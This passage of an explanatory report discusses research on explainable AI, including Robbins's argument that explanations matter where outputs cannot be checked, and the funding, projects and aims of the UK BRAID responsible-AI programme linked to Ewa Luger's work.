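The study covers one organisation, and Simkute alone collected and analysed the interviews. The two scientists who worked with the developers needed to for their projects, so they may have had more reason to persist than the others. PhD students are also not ideal for testing ideas about experts, because the 2021 framework defines expertise by long practice.

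### Whether explanations improve decisions

The philosopher Scott Robbins is more sceptical. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), he argues that the need for an explanation depends on whether anyone can check the output. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is right, and the doctor gains no control by learning which edge pattern led to the result. Nobody can check in the same way whether a hiring model picked the best candidate.

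In the hiring case the reasons matter a great deal, but methods such as SHAP only estimate them from outside, and the user cannot tell how good the estimate is. Robbins compares this to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without talking to its members. He concludes that such explanations have no ethical value, although they can give researchers new hypotheses, such as an unexpected sign of skin cancer. Where people need to know the reasons, he would avoid opaque models.

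Ada's picture fits this argument because she needed a way to check a face. The 2026 experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues also fit it. People followed an always-wrong assistant much less often if they learned the correct answer after each conversation. Being able to check the answers protected them from persuasive reasons, even though they were not experts in the subjects.

Robbins's argument is weaker where checks take a lot of time or money, or never happen. A doctor has little reason to order a biopsy for a mole that the model classifies as harmless, so a missed cancer may go unnoticed. At the research centre, one scientist checked a few results by eye and looked at more if several were wrong. An explanation that identified the doubtful results would save time, even though the scientist could in principle check them all.

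Technical training does not seem to solve the problem. Robbins cites a 2024 experiment in which people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning classified cases with or without SHAP explanations. The explanations confused them and did not improve their performance.

Other researchers still think that explanations better matched to their audience can help. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) tell designers to ask who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. They consider SHAP suitable for developers and auditors, but for doctors and patients they prefer counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Their framework includes the people a decision affects, whom the 2021 framework leaves out. But they illustrate it with an imagined case, so it too is still a proposal.

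Many user studies have tested explanations, but they measure different things. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and sorted the measures into six groups. Common measures in the field include trust, satisfaction and task performance, which can conflict. Participants in Buçinca's experiment disliked the designs that most reduced their overreliance, so an expert's approval of an explanation is weak evidence that it improves her decisions.

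## How BRAID is built and what Luger's research brings to it

BRAID began at the University of Edinburgh in autumn 2022, a few months after Luger's ICE-AI project with the BBC ended. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), part of the national research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), funds BRAID. Its partners are BBC Research and Development and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a non-profit that studies how AI affects people and tries to influence policy.

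BRAID has grown, but its published budgets are hard to compare. Edinburgh Innovations' *Ensuring Responsible Governance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a three-year programme worth £3.5 million. IHBC's *How the arts and humanities are crucial to responsible AI*, a repost of BRAID's 2023 launch essay, puts the AHRC's investment at £8.5 million. The smaller sum probably paid for the core team, and the larger one for both the team and grants. The Institute for Design Informatics' *BRAID* gives a later figure of £15.9 million over six years, from 2022 to 2028. However, UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*, updated in October 2026, gives an end date of May 2029, which is more likely to be correct because it is more recent and comes from the funder.

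### The divides and the grants

UKRI defines responsible AI as developing and using AI in ways that address ethical concerns and minimise the risk of harm. BRAID's "responsible AI ecosystem" consists of the researchers, companies, public bodies, regulators and communities that shape how this happens. The launch essay describes several divides among them. Universities, companies and governments have different vocabularies, methods and incentives, so research often fails to reach the people who could use it. Schools and universities teach technical skills separately from values, history and culture. People who live with the effects of AI rarely have a say in its design.

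The programme pays for several kinds of work to bridge these divides:

| Type of award | Number | Duration | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping projects | 10 (£2.2 million) | Six months from February 2024 | Define responsible AI in one sector and find partners |
| First fellowships | 17 (£2.4 million) | 12 or 18 months | Have a researcher work with an outside organisation on a current problem |
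| Demonstrators | 3 | Three years from January 2025 | Try out a solution in a real setting |
| UK-US projects | 7 | Up to two years, funded in 2025 | Study the ethical, legal and social effects of AI |

The scoping projects covered sectors such as education, policing and the creative industries. One of them, CREAATIF, suggested that generative AI may already be harming UK creative workers more than helping them (Tollon and Vallor, 2025, *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*).

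Carter's *New £2.4m initiative to pair researchers and firms for responsible AI* describes the first 17 fellowships, which cost about £141,000 each on average. Partner organisations set many of the problems, though researchers could also propose their own partner. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Academics and industry unite for responsible AI*, Microsoft Research asked how to create "joyful and empowering experiences" with AI, and Inter-Ikea asked how a company's culture affects the way it adopts AI. The university's *Edinburgh academics help expand responsible AI fellowship programme in UK Government* describes seven later fellowships that BRAID runs with the British Academy to place researchers in government departments. UKRI counted 25 fellowships in total by October 2026.

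A demonstrator has to test a practical measure that researchers design with partners outside universities. The three projects are very different:

- A team led from the University of London is working with musicians on tools that would give them credit and payment for live performances.
- A team led by the University of Nottingham is studying the use of AI to create, archive and conserve artworks. Part of the project involves disabled dancers, because motion capture and virtual reality often assume a standard body, according to Goldsmiths' *Computing researchers partners on responsible AI demonstrator projects*.
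- A team led by Bath Spa University is looking for better ways to measure AI's environmental impact.

They run until about the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge their results.

BRAID was still expanding in autumn 2026. Pirie (2026) announced another round of fellowships in *BRAID to launch new funding calls on Thursday 3 September*. BRAID UK's *Open Opportunities* listed funding of up to £220,000 for AI that would make the Edinburgh festivals more accessible to deaf audiences.

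### From a fellowship to a broadcaster's strategy

In May 2024 Kate Wright of the University of Edinburgh began an 18-month BRAID fellowship, worth £167,000, on responsible AI in international public media. Melissa Terras, who worked with Luger on the Right to Repair cards, was also involved. Public broadcasters have to decide how to use AI without losing their audience's trust, and the BBC interviews in Luger's newsroom study had already shown how little journalists might know about the AI around them. In July 2025 the Public Media Alliance, an association of public broadcasters, published a 34-page report from the project.

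Macapagal (November 2026) reported in *BRAID research project shapes new AI strategy at Ukraine's National Public Broadcasting* that BRAID-funded research had influenced a new AI strategy at Suspilne, Ukraine's independent public broadcaster. The subject suggests this was Wright's research.

If so, the grant took two and a half years to influence a decision by an organisation outside the UK. The account comes from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, which hosts BRAID, and "influenced" could mean anything from a few suggestions to most of the strategy. The strategy also may not change how anyone works. It would be a stronger result if journalists at Suspilne knew which of their tools use AI and felt able to question them.

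### What Vallor and Luger argue together

In autumn 2023, the UK government was preparing for the first global AI Safety Summit and recruiting technical experts to assess advanced models. Vallor and Luger (2023) argued in *A shrinking path to safety* that technical expertise was necessary but not sufficient.

Vallor and Luger drew on failures in other fields. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies for the average male body, and women died in car crashes at higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, were less accurate on darker skin, so during the COVID pandemic they missed dangerously low levels in some patients. In both cases, they argued, experts with narrow knowledge had assumed that what was safe for one group was safe for everyone.

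They also say that some questions have no technical answer. The summit aimed to keep advanced AI in line with "our values and intentions", but an engineer has no special authority to decide whose values those are. A technical test also cannot settle how much liberty or justice people should give up for safety.

The examples support the case for mixed teams, but they are weaker support for the essay's claim that safety is "a human and social concern, not a technical one", since the remedies, such as better dummies and more accurate sensors, are technical. Elsewhere in the essay, published by the Edinburgh Futures Institute, Vallor and Luger take the more convincing position that technical methods are one part of making AI safe.

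They offer BRAID as an example of the broader approach. Earlier in 2023, BRAID had worked with the Department for Culture, Media and Sport and representatives of the Office for AI. Researchers advised policymakers on the risks of generative AI, its effects on the creative industries and the history of technology governance.

### The 2025 landscape study

The launch essay promised a study of the whole field that both directors would supervise. Fabio Tollon and Vallor, but not Luger, wrote the first part, which appeared in June 2025. They trace ideas about responsibility and computing from the 1950s onwards and find that "responsible AI" has no agreed meaning. People use the term for a field of research, a goal for companies and governments, a kind of product and a community. A company could therefore call itself responsible because it has published principles, even if its products treat people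 unfairly.

Technology companies and consulting firms began using the label in 2017, and by 2019 there were more than 80 sets of guidelines. Tollon and Vallor then describe a retreat. Google, Meta and Microsoft broke up or cut teams working on responsible AI, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI weapons. That month the US and UK declined to sign an international statement calling for AI that is safe, inclusive and transparent.

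Tollon and Vallor draw seven lessons:

- AI changes too quickly for fixed checklists, so people have to keep monitoring systems after release.
- Communities that a system affects should help to shape it, even if they never use it.
- Narrowly technical approaches do not work, because they miss the social setting and harms that are hard to count.
- AI needs public trust, which its developers have to earn.
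- Good intentions are not enough. If a team leader can only win promotion by rushing out a product, her team's ethical concerns are unlikely to stop her.
- Ethics and law cover only part of the problem. Politics, money, culture and the environment matter too.
- Responsible AI is work that never ends, like looking after an ecosystem.

The third lesson is the most contentious. Tollon and Vallor cite repeated failures in areas such as facial recognition, predictive policing and hiring, but they do not compare technical fixes that worked with those that failed. They also praise *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which exposed a social harm by measuring how much worse facial recognition performed on darker-skinned women. The problem seems to be more a poor choice of what to measure than measurement itself.

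Tollon and Vallor illustrate the lessons with BRAID's own projects, many of which had barely begun. The projects show how the programme hopes to act on each lesson, but they are not evidence that its approach works.

### What comes from Luger's research

The clearest link between Luger's research and BRAID is *Explainability in Expert Contexts* (2024), a report by Simkute, whose doctorate Luger supervised. Its publication record lists BRAID's AHRC grant as its source of funding. Luger's co-directorship alone does not show that BRAID uses her findings.

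Simkute applies the concerns of her thesis to public services, where AI increasingly informs decisions in policing, healthcare, social work and immigration. A system might predict a diagnosis or the outcome of a visa application. It may have been trained on biased or incomplete data, and it cannot account for everything that makes a case unusual. An expert such as a social worker could correct for this, but experts often cannot tell whether to trust an output. Simkute therefore recommends ways to make explanations more useful in each setting. BRAID funded the report, which extends research from Luger's group beyond newsrooms and laboratories.

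Bronwyn Jones, who worked with Luger on the 2021 framework and the newsroom study, also appears with her in the Institute for Design Informatics' *Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID)*. The Institute also links Jones to projects on intelligible AI and on AI in public service media. The BBC worked with Luger before it became a BRAID partner. Those earlier projects may well have helped bring it into BRAID, though the partnership alone does not prove this.

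Other similarities are weaker evidence. At the research centre Simkute studied, the scientists who worked closely with the AI developers had the best experience, and BRAID's fellowships also bring researchers and outside organisations together. But BRAID announced its plan for fellowships in 2023, before Simkute and Luger published that study. Luger told Carter that the fellowships offered "opportunities for deeper relationships and joint impact", which is a general reason for partnerships with no particular connection to her findings.

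None of the seven lessons is about whether people understand the systems they use, which is the main question in Luger's studies. The lesson about technical approaches fits her work, but many researchers in the field hold the same view. Her influence is easier to see in BRAID's people and in Simkute's report than in its general account of responsible AI.

### Art as a way of explaining AI

Three years before BRAID began, Luger and her co-authors argued in the proposal *Experiential AI* (Hemment, Aylett and colleagues, 2019) that artists could help people understand AI where technical explanations fell short. One of those co-authors, Vaishak Belle, later became a co-investigator on BRAID.

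Hemment and colleagues objected that explainable AI treated explanation mainly as a technical problem. People want to know why a system made one decision and not another, and they seldom learn this from a description of its internal logic. An artist can make a system's behaviour visible. Mario Klingemann, for example, makes images that reveal distortions in how an algorithm interprets visual input. The images give people something concrete to discuss, which can help them learn about the system.

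To try this out, the Edinburgh group opened a call for artists in residence in August 2019 with the Edinburgh International Festival and Ars Electronica, an arts organisation in Linz. The proposal did not include a test of what audiences learned. Hemment and colleagues acknowledged that vivid images can give people the wrong mental model of AI. The strange images of DeepDream, a program that exaggerates the patterns a neural network detects, shaped popular ideas of AI, but the researchers doubted how well the images represented such networks.

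Art is also better suited to explaining a kind of system than a single decision. An exhibition about credit scoring might tell the energy customer from the first section that companies score people like her. She would need to know that before she could ask why she has to pay in advance, though the exhibition would not answer that question.

A stronger example from Tollon and Vallor is *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's map of the labour, raw materials and infrastructure behind an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. The map would not have helped Siri's users work out why a request failed, but it shows them how much labour and how many resources such a device requires, which they could not learn by talking to it. Teachers now use the map in classrooms.

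*XAIxArts Manifesto* (2025) takes the idea further by calling for artists' residencies inside AI laboratories and for exhibitions with talks and workshops. BRAID has similarly commissioned seven artworks for *Tipping Point*, an exhibition at Edinburgh's festivals in August 2025. UKRI says each work gave audiences a new way of thinking about AI, but interviews with visitors would be better evidence. For August 2027, BRAID UK's *Creative Commissions* offers about seven more awards of £8,000 to £12,000 each. It asks artists to treat responsible AI as a matter of relationships and obligations rather than a checklist.

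Artists may themselves need help with AI. For *From Blank Box to Creative Partner*, a paper listed in the Institute for Design Informatics' programme *University of Edinburgh at CHI 2026* (2026), Charlotte Bird, Caterina Moruzzi and Luger followed one professional artist for ten weeks to study how the artist began to use generative AI. They set no tasks so that they could see what patterns emerged.

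The artist's physical surroundings and materials shaped much of what happened on the screen. The artist prompted the AI in short bursts, then took time to absorb the results, and ideas returned after several days. The successful sessions involved some discomfort and tension, which software companies usually try to remove. A chatbot's single text box is also designed for people who already know what to ask for.

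The paper proposes four design patterns. "Park-and-resurface" would presumably let an artist put an idea aside and have it return later, and "warm-up modes" would ease the start of a session. "Affect-to-action bridges" would help turn a feeling about a result into a next step, while "comfort controls" would let the artist adjust how challenging the system is. These are ideas for prototypes, and a study of one artist can't show whether they would suit others, who might have found the discomfort merely annoying and stopped. Bird, Moruzzi and Luger limit their conclusions to this case.

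The paper's subject fits BRAID well and Luger is a co-author, but the abstract does not list a funder, so it is unclear whether BRAID funded it.

### Vague aims and limited power

One objection to a programme for "responsible AI" is that the term can mean almost anything, and Tollon and Vallor accept much of this. They warn of "ethics-washing", in which a company uses the language of responsibility to cover bad practice, often by choosing a narrow definition that suits it. BRAID responds by working out what the term means in particular settings, such as a school or a police force. This makes the term more useful, but it also means a sector can choose a definition that is easy to meet.

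BRAID also has little power over the companies that build the most widely used systems. It can place a researcher at Microsoft for a year, but it cannot make Microsoft act on the results. Microsoft laid off an ethics team, although it kept its Office of Responsible AI. Tollon and Vallor's lesson about incentives suggests that better knowledge will change little if delay costs a company money. Fellowships in government departments are more promising because governments can change those incentives, but the fellows can only advise, and ministers may prefer faster growth.

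Results are hard to measure too. If responsible AI is never finished, BRAID can't be said to have succeeded or failed at any point. Pirie writes that its projects have influenced policy, helped organisations to use AI responsibly and engaged with public understanding of AI, but gives no figures. UKRI mostly counts awards and exhibitions. The Suspilne case is more specific, and BRAID could follow it up with the methods Luger used at the BBC, by interviewing the journalists a year later, asking where they think AI is used, and comparing their answers with what the newsroom actually uses.
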